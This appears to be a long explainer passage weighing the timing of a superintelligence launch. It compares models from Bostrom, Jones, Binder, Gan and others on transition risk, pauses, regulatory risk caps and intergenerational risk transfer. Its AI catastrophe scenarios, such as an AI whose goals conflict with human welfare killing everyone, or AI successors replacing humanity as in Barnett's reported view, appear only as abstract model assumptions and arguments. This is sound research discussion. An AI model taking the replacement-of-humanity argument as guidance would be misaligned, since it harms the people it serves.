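An impatient person might launch AI sooner and still be less willing to accept the risk of AI overall. If AI made life twice as good, discounting the future would raise the risk at which it is best to stop waiting and launch from 32% to 37%. But it would lower the largest risk worth taking, when the alternative is never having AI, from 99% to 72%.

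In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to work with, then slows as they use up the easier improvements. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests during the pause can reveal danger, it is better to base the length of the pause on the results than to fix it in advance. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes.

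### The old and the young

People alive today have conflicting interests that the averages don't show. Someone who expects to die soon loses more by waiting. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, a person expected to live ten more years would do best if AI were launched at once, while a person expected to live 60 more years would do best if it were launched in about 15 years. By then, more than three-quarters of the first group would be dead.

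The conflict is probably sharper than the calculation shows, because giving each person a constant death rate exaggerates the danger that young people face in the near future. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects AI to bring to everyone, so that person would gain almost no safety from AI arriving a year sooner.

He adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, that favours launching earlier. But the result depends on who counts as badly off. On one view, a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. That view favours a much later launch, because the old have little to gain from AI and the young have a normal lifespan to lose.

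Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life. He argues that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others assume, but much weaker evidence about the value of a thousand extra years, which nobody has experienced.

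Affection between generations might soften the conflict. Grandparents may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Even so, children are among those with the most to lose from an early launch, and they have the least say in the decision.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

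AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much existential risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. People have more to lose by dying as they grow richer, so they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At that point, a 1% chance of losing everything cancels out a 10% rise in consumption. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000).

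How soon people should stop depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. Economists describe this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling.

With γ at 1, Jones finds that people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, they should not use it at all at either value of γ. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

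Jones points out that lower mortality, unlike extra wealth, is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how long people can expect to live. If AI reduces mortality, large existential risks can therefore be worth taking even when extra wealth has little value. He notes that poor people would accept more risk for higher living standards than rich people would, so his model also has a conflict among people alive today.

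Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include economic growth without AI and pauses that make AI safer. People gain less by gambling on AI if the economy would grow anyway. Houlden later fixed an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that pausing is best in some cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that tolerance for risk is much lower when γ is above 1. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between growth of 1.75% a year with humans in charge and perhaps 30% with AI making the main decisions. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk of this if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

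The lowest of these figures depends on an odd assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If γ is 2, people that rich are already so close to the ceiling that AI could add almost nothing to their well-being. Jones's value for a year of life implies that Americans consume only about seven times the level at which life would be no better than death. Using that multiple of seven in the planner's calculation raises the tolerable risk from about 0.001% to about 8%.

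That is still far below the 97% in Bostrom's simplest case, mainly because the planner gains wealth but no extra years of life. Together, these models suggest that people alive today should not run a large risk for wealth alone, unless its value falls unusually slowly. Their case for accepting a high transition risk depends on medicine that would extend their lives.

### What safety is worth to the living

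A person who would accept a risk still has reason to reduce it. If a successful transition gives a person alive today 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of transition risk lowers that person's life expectancy by 14 years.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated how much people should spend on AI safety for their own sake, giving no weight to future generations. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his main scenario, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP in each of those ten years.

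Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran the calculation with many different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged above 8% of GDP a year, and in most cases it was above 1%. Spending nothing was best only when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. These estimates use an ordinary value for a life and leave out any extra centuries of life that AI might provide. Including those centuries would make safety worth more.

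Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the enormous value of the far future, because that argument would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. An appeal to the interests of living people avoids this problem and supports making AI safer as well as building it.

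### Is a longer life expectancy enough?

In a footnote, Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. His simplest formula then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years. One critic called the certain death of 97% a horrible bargain and argued that a 97% chance of everyone dying is even worse, because the 3% who survive in the other case could at least have children and rebuild.

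He replied that the formula shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would have a very unequal outcome. He is right to separate life expectancy from acceptability, but this means that higher life expectancy cannot justify the risk by itself. His point about inequality is less convincing, because extinction is equal only in that it leaves nobody alive. The objection also applies to his more moderate results. In one of them, people wait nine years for a 50% risk to fall and still launch at 32%, which by the same reasoning is as bad as killing about a third of the world.

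Many living people would also regard the end of humanity as a loss beyond their own deaths, but his models leave out concern for people not yet born. Suppose people had a modest concern for posterity, enough to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 5% a year, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%.

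Bostrom told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, and that voters and governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He is probably right about governments, but their citizens may still care whether humanity survives.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, gives great weight to people alive today for a different reason. He argues that AI systems might replace humanity and build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and that nobody has shown that their welfare would matter less than ours. The clearest loss from an AI catastrophe would then be the deaths of the people alive at the time, rather than the loss of nearly everything of value in the future, as the usual case for delay assumes. He concludes that the interests of people alive at the time should carry most weight, including their interest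 in medical advances that they would miss if AI were delayed. He thinks that speeding up makes sense for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%, and delay for someone who puts it above 50%.

If Barnett is right, the netting argument becomes stronger, because a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no such successors. But his argument relies heavily on our ignorance. We know that human lives can be worth living but not whether an AI civilisation would feel anything, so even someone with no prejudice in favour of humans has a reason to value a human future more highly.

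Another objection is that people might extend their lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is. If medicine had a 30% chance of giving the average living person 1,400 years anyway, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 448 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 68%.

The effect on waiting could be larger. Suppose doctors had already cured ageing, and only the 0.1% background hazard and a few ordinary dangers remained. People facing a 10% transition risk that fell by 5% a year would then do best to wait about 33 years, until the risk was below 2%, whereas people who still age would do best to launch at once. A cure for ageing would therefore bring the interests of the living much closer to those of later generations. Bostrom agrees that such a cure would justify a longer wait, but progress has been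 slow, and new treatments take years to test and distribute.

The benefits might also reach only some people. If half of humanity received the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, the break-even risk based on average life expectancy would still be about 94%, but the other half would run the risk for almost no benefit. Some critics also fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to an AI or to the people who control it. The formula treats death as the worst outcome, so including these others would lower the break-even risk.

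In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises both the narrowness of Bostrom's analysis and its presentation. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the recommendation. The criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom states the restriction in his title and says his models do not imply any particular policy. But Bostrom also offers practical advice at the end, which a reader could easily take as a verdict on what humanity should do.

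Häggström also thinks that most people would reject the trade, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery strengthens his point, because a heart patient can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a transition that somebody else had launched. A majority vote would not fully solve this problem, since the old and the sick could outvote young people who would be safer waiting.

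## Would waiting or speeding up change who carries the risk?

The netting argument usually compares building AI now with never building it. People could also build it later, after more safety work, and including that option can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose the transition risk is 20%, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch ends that hazard. Humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years is then 80% if AI arrives now and 37% if it never arrives, so the netting argument favours AI now. But if each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk, waiting 29 years would reduce that risk to below 1% while exposing humanity to a background risk of about 3%. The chance of survival would then be 96%.

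### The best moment for humanity

Damon Binder published a simple model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom describes it as a trade-off between the background risk that builds up while waiting and the one-off risk of launching. Binder assumes that people can launch whenever they like, that a launch either secures humanity's future or ends it, and that only humanity's survival matters.

If people launch after *t* years, humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch:

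chance of survival = e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the transition risk at the time of launch. It falls by a proportion α each year, which is the same as falling continuously at the rate *r* = −ln(1 − α). A little more waiting lowers the transition risk at the rate *r* × *x*. It also adds background risk at the rate λ, although that matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, a share of 1 − *x*. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

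*r* × *x* = λ × (1 − *x*), so *x** = λ / (*r* + λ)

When α is small, *r* is almost equal to α, and the formula becomes λ / (α + λ). With α at 10% and λ at 0.1%, this gives about 1%. Humanity gains by waiting until the transition risk falls to that level, after which another year would add more background risk than it would remove from the launch.

### The best moment for the living

A person alive today is much more likely to die of illness or old age than in a catastrophe. Suppose that person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year and could gain 1,400 years of life from the transition, while the risk of the transition falls by 10% a year (α). By Bostrom's timing formula, the best time for that person is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

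At that point, waiting another year would cut transition risk by nearly two percentage points. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and about four-fifths of those who died would otherwise have survived the launch. The loss is slightly larger than the gain, and the extra year of ordinary life makes up the difference.

The thresholds of 1% and 19% lead to very different launch dates. These are the results for a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year:

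| Launch date | Transition risk at launch | Humanity's chance of survival | Life expectancy of a person alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 1,120 years |
| In 8 months (best for the living) | 19% | 81% | 1,121 years |
| In 10 years | 7% | 92% | 1,023 years |
| In 29 years (best for humanity) | 0.9% | 96% | 692 years |
| Never | none | falls towards zero | 40 years |

If the living chose the date in their own interest, they would launch 28 years earlier than would be best for humanity's survival. They would face the higher risk themselves but also receive the medicine. Their descendants could have the same medicine after a later launch, so the early date would give them almost no benefit and a much larger chance of never existing. The living would be risking their descendants' existence for their own benefit.

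Launching AI now also makes every later generation less likely to be born than launching it in 29 years would. Nobody's chance of being born falls below 96% with the later launch, compared with 80% with a launch now. This comparison has no break-even date. The 223-year figure comes from comparing AI now with no AI at all, so it doesn't apply here.

Waiting leaves some risk with people born in the meantime. A child born ten years from now would face about a 3% chance of dying in an existential catastrophe under the later launch, and none if an early launch had already succeeded. But the early launch would have had a 20% chance of preventing the child's birth. Counting both dangers, the child is better off if people wait.

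The 29-year wait is bad for people alive today because, at a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, more than half of them would die before launch and miss a cure for ageing. If AI could end the background hazard but brought no medical benefits, the best wait for them would be about 31 years, slightly longer than the best wait for humanity. The conflict over timing therefore comes almost entirely from the medical benefits.

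A ten-year delay looks like an attractive compromise. It would give humanity three-quarters of the extra safety available from the best possible delay, and would shorten the life expectancy of people alive today by about 9%. That is still a large loss, nearly a century per person on Bostrom's assumptions, but policymakers who gave any serious weight to later generations would probably accept some of it.

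Governments may have their own reasons to hurry. If a government cared only about its own survival, saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and α were 10%, it would launch at a transition risk of about 9%. Most of the people exposed to that risk would live in other countries. Progress in safety could therefore help less than it appears to, since a new technique might bring the risk down to 9%, and so prompt a launch, before other countries had agreed on a stricter limit.

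### If waiting brings little safety

Everything so far depends on α. The table shows how the thresholds and the best waits change with it, again starting from a 20% transition risk and with a background hazard of 0.1% a year:

| Rate of safety progress (α) | Humanity launches at | Humanity's best wait | The living launch at | Best wait for the living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any risk | none | 97% | none |
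| 0.1% | 50% | none | 93% | none |
| 1% | 9% | 79 years | 69% | none |
| 5% | 1.9% | 46 years | 32% | none |
| 10% | 0.9% | 29 years | 19% | 8 months |
| 20% | 0.4% | 17 years | 10% | 3 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 7 years | 3% | 2.6 years |

Waiting a year benefits humanity if it removes more than about 0.4% of the transition risk, but it benefits people alive today only if it removes more than about 9%. Between those rates, waiting is good for humanity but not for them. Someone would therefore have to be very sceptical about safety research to reject any delay on humanity's behalf.

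If α is zero, waiting leaves the transition risk unchanged and only shifts it to different people. An eighty-year delay would spare nearly everyone alive today the transition and impose it on their grandchildren, after exposing humanity to another eighty years of background hazard. This is the only case in which delay would clearly pass the danger on. In the model, launching at once is then the better choice whatever the risk, because the background hazard is assumed to be permanent.

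If α is negative, meaning that AI becomes more dangerous while people wait, both groups should want to launch sooner. This could happen if a pause left a lot of computing power unused and companies rushed ahead when it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, warns of this danger in international agreements. A pause by careful developers could also let less careful ones overtake them.

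The background hazard might not stay constant during the wait either. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could increase it by making bioweapons easier to produce or raising the stakes between rival powers enough to cause a war. If such systems raised λ from 0.1% to 1% a year, humanity's best wait would shrink from 29 years to about eight. If λ were 0.01% a year, the best wait would be 51 years. The case for a long delay is therefore strongest if the world can control its other dangers in the meantime.

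### How fast is AI becoming safer?

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could give it an extra year or two. He is well placed to know, though he also runs a company that sells these models. Even if he is right, more productive research may not improve safety faster than the dangers grow.

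Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project expects that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It thinks the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

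Gan treats the safer regime as a one-year pause at the start. For the pause to have this effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. The fall from 75% to 40% corresponds to a yearly α of about 47%, far above the minimum at which people alive today would want to wait.

On those figures, the pause would benefit both the living and later generations. It would raise humanity's chance of survival from 25% to about 60% and, on Bostrom's assumptions about medicine, the life expectancy of a person alive now from 350 years to about 820. If safety kept improving at the same rate, the best wait would be about five years for the living and ten for humanity, so their interests would conflict only over how long to pause.

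These results follow from a few people's judgments, and the 75% is much higher than most estimates. A constant α of 47% would also be surprising, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. Still, short pauses should be assessed separately from long ones, because over a single year the background hazard hardly matters, and even a modest improvement in safety can outweigh the ordinary deaths in the meantime.

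### Proposals to pace development

The AI Futures Project made its proposals for slowing American companies in August 2026, and Gan lists four of them:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced systems, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a delay, for example of nine months, before companies can use their newest models for AI research;
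- a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month.

A limit of 1% a month permits a large total risk. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30%. In Binder's model, with α at 10%, the limit that maximises humanity's survival is about 1% for the whole transition. The companies might stay well below the monthly limit in practice, but a regulator who wanted to protect later generations would do better to limit the total.

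Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that a delay much longer than a year could let a foreign rival catch up. In Gan's example, without further safety research, the most advanced model would exceed the monthly risk limit by a factor of about 57. Bringing it within the limit would take at least 17 months, even if all computing power went to safety research. With a year's delay, the whole period could last 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's central figure, no policy could meet both limits.

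One policy that comes close is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original speed. By then companies would have four times as much computing power, because Gan assumes that the supply doubles every six months. They could repeat the original research with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If research productivity were 69% of the central figure, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

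The productivity requirements stay the same if the full-speed risk is below 75% and the monthly limit is lower in proportion. They depend on how far safety research can reduce the danger relative to the reduction the regulator demands.

If safety research achieved nothing, some of the same proposals would increase the risk, because slower development would mean more months with dangerous models in use and no extra protection. In Gan's example, the minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The delay on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most when the models are most dangerous.

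An early pause could help even without any safety progress, because companies would have more computing power when they resumed and would pass through the dangerous stages faster. In Gan's example, a one-year pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. After about the thirteenth month, a pause would raise the chance. The result assumes that advancing faster does not make each advance riskier, which people who worry about a rush after a pause would dispute.

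All these proposals shift the danger within a span of a few years, so most of the people exposed to it would be the same. Binder's 29-year wait would change who is exposed, but it would also need rivals to cooperate, because a country with a lead of less than a year cannot choose such a date alone.

### The case for hurrying through danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most careful argument that faster technological progress could make humanity safer. They begin with a hazard curve, which shows the yearly risk of existential catastrophe at each level of technology. The total danger is this yearly risk added up over time. If humanity moves through the levels twice as fast, it spends half as long at each one, which halves the total danger.

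Suppose humanity faces a century of dangerous technology. The yearly risk of catastrophe rises steadily from zero to 0.4% after fifty years, then falls steadily back to zero. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 18%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts fifty years and the chance falls to 9.5%.

But people alive at the start would face more danger. The chance of catastrophe over the first 25 years would be 4.9% instead of 2.5%, because the riskier technologies would arrive sooner. After fifty years the accumulated risk would be the same on both paths, and only later generations would be more likely to live because of the faster progress. So under this argument, as under the netting argument, earlier people would run a higher risk for the sake of later ones, unless faster progress also gives the earlier people something else they want.

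The reasoning holds only if the danger eventually falls far enough for humanity to have some chance of lasting safety. Permanent stagnation would rule that out, because a society that stopped at a dangerous level of technology would face the same danger forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if humanity kept reliving the past century, with its nuclear standoffs, it would presumably end in catastrophe one of those times.

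Growing wealth is a reason to expect the danger to fall. As in Jones's model, people have more to lose by dying as they grow richer, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Better technology also lets them pay for safety and still consume more than before. The yearly risk rises as dangerous technologies arrive, then falls as society spends more on controlling them, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

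In the model's central example, from the 2024 version, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. This result requires welfare to approach a ceiling as consumption grows (a γ above 1, in Jones's terms). Otherwise people would never sacrifice enough consumption to lower the hazard permanently.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites research showing that health has taken a growing share of spending and of research, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this protects people from ordinary illness and accidents. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing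 existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, such as rules that prevent risky activities, but it gives little reason to think that governments are close to the best policy.

Speeding up also adds less safety than one might expect from the argument. In the central example, jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises humanity's chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the jump also raised the transition risk of AI by little more than one percentage point.

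In the newest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more confident about growth in general. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually increases the danger and that people must outrun risk. But the passages it quotes are more guarded, acknowledging that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk and that faster growth can raise it.

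### Why AI may be an exception

The hazard curve measures state risk, which moving faster reduces by shortening the time spent in danger. Moving faster does not reduce transition risk in the same way. If ten inventions each carry a 1% risk, introducing them twice as fast leaves the total risk unchanged, because humanity still faces all ten risks.

If haste makes each invention more dangerous, speeding up raises the total risk. Suppose that doubling the speed triples the yearly risk. The inventions arrive in half the time, so the total risk is one and a half times as large. For AI, haste has this effect if α is positive. An earlier launch then carries a higher transition risk, so any benefit from speeding up has to come from ending other dangers sooner.

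Good policy could soften this result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a society that already makes sacrifices for safety may respond to faster progress with stricter precautions, enough to lower the total risk even if moving faster makes each step more dangerous. They warn that their model may make this look easier than it is, because it assumes that one precaution can protect against several inventions at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases might do that, but each laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment.

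The other difficulty is that their main result concerns a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the risk, including defences. Hurrying AI might speed up one technology but not the rules and institutions that control it. In their example, a dangerous technology advances while safety measures improve at a fixed pace. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if the technology advances slowly enough, but none if it advances too fast for the safety measures to keep up.

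The effect of speeding up also depends on the technology. Clancy considers a scenario in which general science advances faster while AI develops at its usual pace. Terrorists might then be able to engineer deadly viruses before AI could help defend against them. Delaying general science would give the defences a chance to be ready first.

That could be an argument for speeding up AI, much like Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. But AI may also make the weapons arrive sooner. Clancy cites a 2023 working paper by Soice and colleagues suggesting that language models could tutor people trying to develop bioweapons. Faster AI would then speed up both attack and defence, and its effect on safety would depend on which it sped up more.

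In 1955, John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back harmful technologies while letting useful ones advance, because the two are too closely related. He thought efforts to separate them might last five years at most. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable now if AI is about to change society. This reply is persuasive, but it supports speeding up defences against particular dangers, which can be done without launching a superintelligence sooner.

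## Is this a transfer of risk from later generations to earlier ones?

A town that builds a flood wall may push the water onto a village downstream, moving part of the risk from the town to the village. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple warned that health and safety rules sometimes have this effect. Graham and Wiener, in their book *Risk vs. Risk*, call the new dangers that a protective measure creates "countervailing risks".

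A choice is a risk transfer if it meets four conditions:

- There is a baseline, meaning what would happen without the choice.
- Some people face more risk than they would at the baseline.
- Other people face less.
- The same choice produces both changes.

Insurance also transfers risk, but the party that takes on the risk gets something in exchange, according to Open Risk Manual's *Risk Transfer*. The village gets nothing in exchange, and an AI transition would be more like the flood wall than like insurance, because later generations cannot pay earlier ones for the danger.

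With a 10% transition risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, building AI instead of never building it raises a living person's risk of dying in an existential catastrophe from 3.9% to 10%. For someone born two centuries from now, it lowers that risk from 7.7% to zero. On these figures, AI seems to meet all four conditions.

The answer changes if waiting would make AI much safer. Launching now would then shift risk from earlier generations to later ones, giving people alive today medical benefits while exposing their descendants to more risk. Earlier generations take on risk for later ones only if the realistic alternative to AI now is no AI at all, or AI that waiting would hardly make safer.

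### Who loses if humanity dies out

An AI catastrophe would kill the people alive at the time and prevent every later generation from existing, so the loss would not fall only on the people who ran the risk.

Philosophers disagree about how much that further loss matters. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Torres holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On a "further-loss view", the absence of later people is also bad. Derek Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.

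Some writers think extinction would also harm the dead, because projects they began would stay unfinished. Günther Anders wrote that the dead would die a second time, because nobody would remember them. Torres adds that the last generation might suffer more than the victims of other disasters, since they would know that nobody was coming after them. These harms would make extinction worse whatever caused it, but they do little to settle who bears the risk of AI.

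To see how much depends on the choice between the two views, suppose that the population stays at 8 billion and everyone otherwise lives for 80 years, so that 100 million people are born each year. These are the expected results over a thousand years, leaving out any medical benefits:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 63% | 10% |
| People alive now who die in the catastrophe | 0.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
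| Later people who die in the catastrophe | 4.7 billion | 0 |
| People born | 63 billion | 90 billion |

An equivalence theorist would look at the two middle rows, where AI adds half a billion expected deaths among the living and removes 4.7 billion among later people. This transfers a large risk to the living but reduces total expected deaths. So someone who thinks the absence of future people is no loss can still accept the netting argument, provided that deaths in the distant future count as much as deaths now. A further-loss theorist would add the bottom row, which shows a gain of 27 billion lives, several times the number of people saved from a violent death.

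The bottom row also shows that comparing chances of catastrophe can mislead, because it ignores when the catastrophe happens. Suppose the transition risk were 50%. AI would still lower the chance of extinction within the millennium from 63% to 50%, so the netting argument would favour it, but the expected number of births would fall from 63 billion to 50 billion. An AI catastrophe would come at the start and prevent all 100 billion births, whereas a catastrophe from another source would probably come centuries later, after many of those people had lived. The break-even risk for a thousand years is therefore 37% when measured by births, compared with 63% when measured by the chance of extinction.

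The same effect delays the date at which AI produces a net gain. With a 10% transition risk, generations born after the break-even date of 105 years gain, but it takes until about year 215 for their gains to make up for the births lost among earlier generations.

Every generation loses if the AI transition fails, but building AI changes their odds in opposite directions. It makes the living less likely to escape a catastrophe and makes people two centuries away more likely to be born. The living therefore bear added risk for the benefit of later generations. The stakes also differ, since the living would lose lives that they already have and care about.

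If AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity, as Matthew Barnett suggests, failure would mainly harm the people alive at the time, and the case for calling AI a risk transfer would be stronger. Torres points out that Bostrom once defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include any AI that replaced us.

### Which later people would be better off?

In *The Further Future* (1983), Parfit used a case called the Risky Policy to raise a difficulty about benefits and harms to later people. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) discusses a later version of the case, in which a community buries nuclear waste where no earthquake can occur for the next few centuries. People enjoy a somewhat higher standard of living for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about 40.

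The policy seems to wrong these people. But like any choice with large effects on the future, it also changed who was born, so without it the victims would never have existed, and their lives were worth living. This is the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that it arises from the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person.

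The Risky Policy benefits early people and endangers later ones, while AI, according to the netting argument, does the opposite. The non-identity problem therefore applies to the people who gain. Living people who died in an AI catastrophe would plainly be worse off because of it. But the safe people of the twenty-third century would be different people from those who would have lived in danger without AI, so AI would move none of them from danger to safety. The 4.7 billion later deaths that AI prevents in the table are deaths of people who, with AI, would never have been born.

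On a strict person-affecting view, the third condition for a transfer then fails. If AI brought only protection from other existential catastrophes, it would raise the risk to people alive now and lower it for hardly anyone in particular, which is harder to defend than a transfer. A supporter could argue that AI would also help people alive now live longer, but that is a separate argument for AI, based on medicine.

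An impersonal view avoids the problem because it does not depend on whether the safer people are the same people who would otherwise face the risk. On this view, a world whose inhabitants face no hazard is better than one whose inhabitants face a 7.7% risk of dying in a catastrophe, and a world with more good lives is better than one with fewer.

Kumar takes a position between these two. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child. This particular child may never have carried the dangerous mutation, but Kumar thinks the parents still put their child at risk. This is because risk depends on what people could know when they chose, and the parents knew the child only as "our child", whoever that turned out to be. People in the further future can likewise face more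 or less risk as a class, even though nobody can yet say who they are.

This preserves the idea of a transfer, because people born two centuries after a successful transition, as a class, face less danger than people born then would have faced without AI. But Kumar counts only protection from catastrophe during later people's lives as a benefit to them, and gives no weight to an interest in coming into existence. That excludes the 27 billion extra births, the largest gain in the table. It also excludes the loss to later generations from a failed transition, since nobody would exist to suffer it. On Kumar's approach, AI looks much more like the flood wall, with the danger falling on one group and the protection going to another.

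Later people's gratitude for the gamble on AI would not show that it was the right choice, though supporters of AI might appeal to it. Later people probably would be grateful if the gamble had made their lives possible, but people born in a world that had rejected AI would have the same reason to be glad of that decision. Kumar makes a similar point about the Risky Policy, whose victims cannot wholly regret it but can still blame the people who chose it.

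The value of later lives might also permit a choice without requiring it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen considers a woman who will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, waiting would be better, but Mogensen doubts that she must wait. He argues that she is allowed to have a blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than a sighted one, so anyone who says she must wait owes an explanation. He admits that this only shifts the burden of proof.

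This relies on a distinction between a reason's power to justify an act that would otherwise be wrong and its power to require an act. You may break a lunch appointment to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, but you may also stay at home and play video games instead of attempting the rescue. You may not break the appointment just to play video games. The chance to save a life therefore has great power to justify and much less power to require. Mogensen suggests that the value of additional happy lives may have no power to require at all.

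If so, the billions of people who might live after a successful transition could help to justify some risk to the living, but nobody would have a duty to build AI for their sake. Supporters of the netting argument may want a stronger conclusion. The case for delay would also be weaker, because nobody would have a duty to wait merely so that more people could exist later. Danger to people already alive is an ordinary moral reason, so it can make a reckless launch wrong.

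### Who decides and who bears the risk

A few companies and governments decide whether to build advanced AI. Most of the people who would die if it went wrong have no part in that decision, so it is misleading to say that the present generation would be taking a risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked few or none of the people whom a new model might endanger. Häggström recognises that the cases differ, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe and the possible harms and benefits are both far larger. He thinks these differences all call for more restraint, but the much larger benefits of AI surely count against it.

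There is a precedent for a few people running a risk on behalf of everyone. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three Manhattan Project physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite, but that does not show that the decision was acceptable. Kumar argues that a driver who speeds past a child on a bicycle has wronged the child even if nobody is hurt. In the same way, a successful AI transition would not prove that its makers had been entitled to attempt it.

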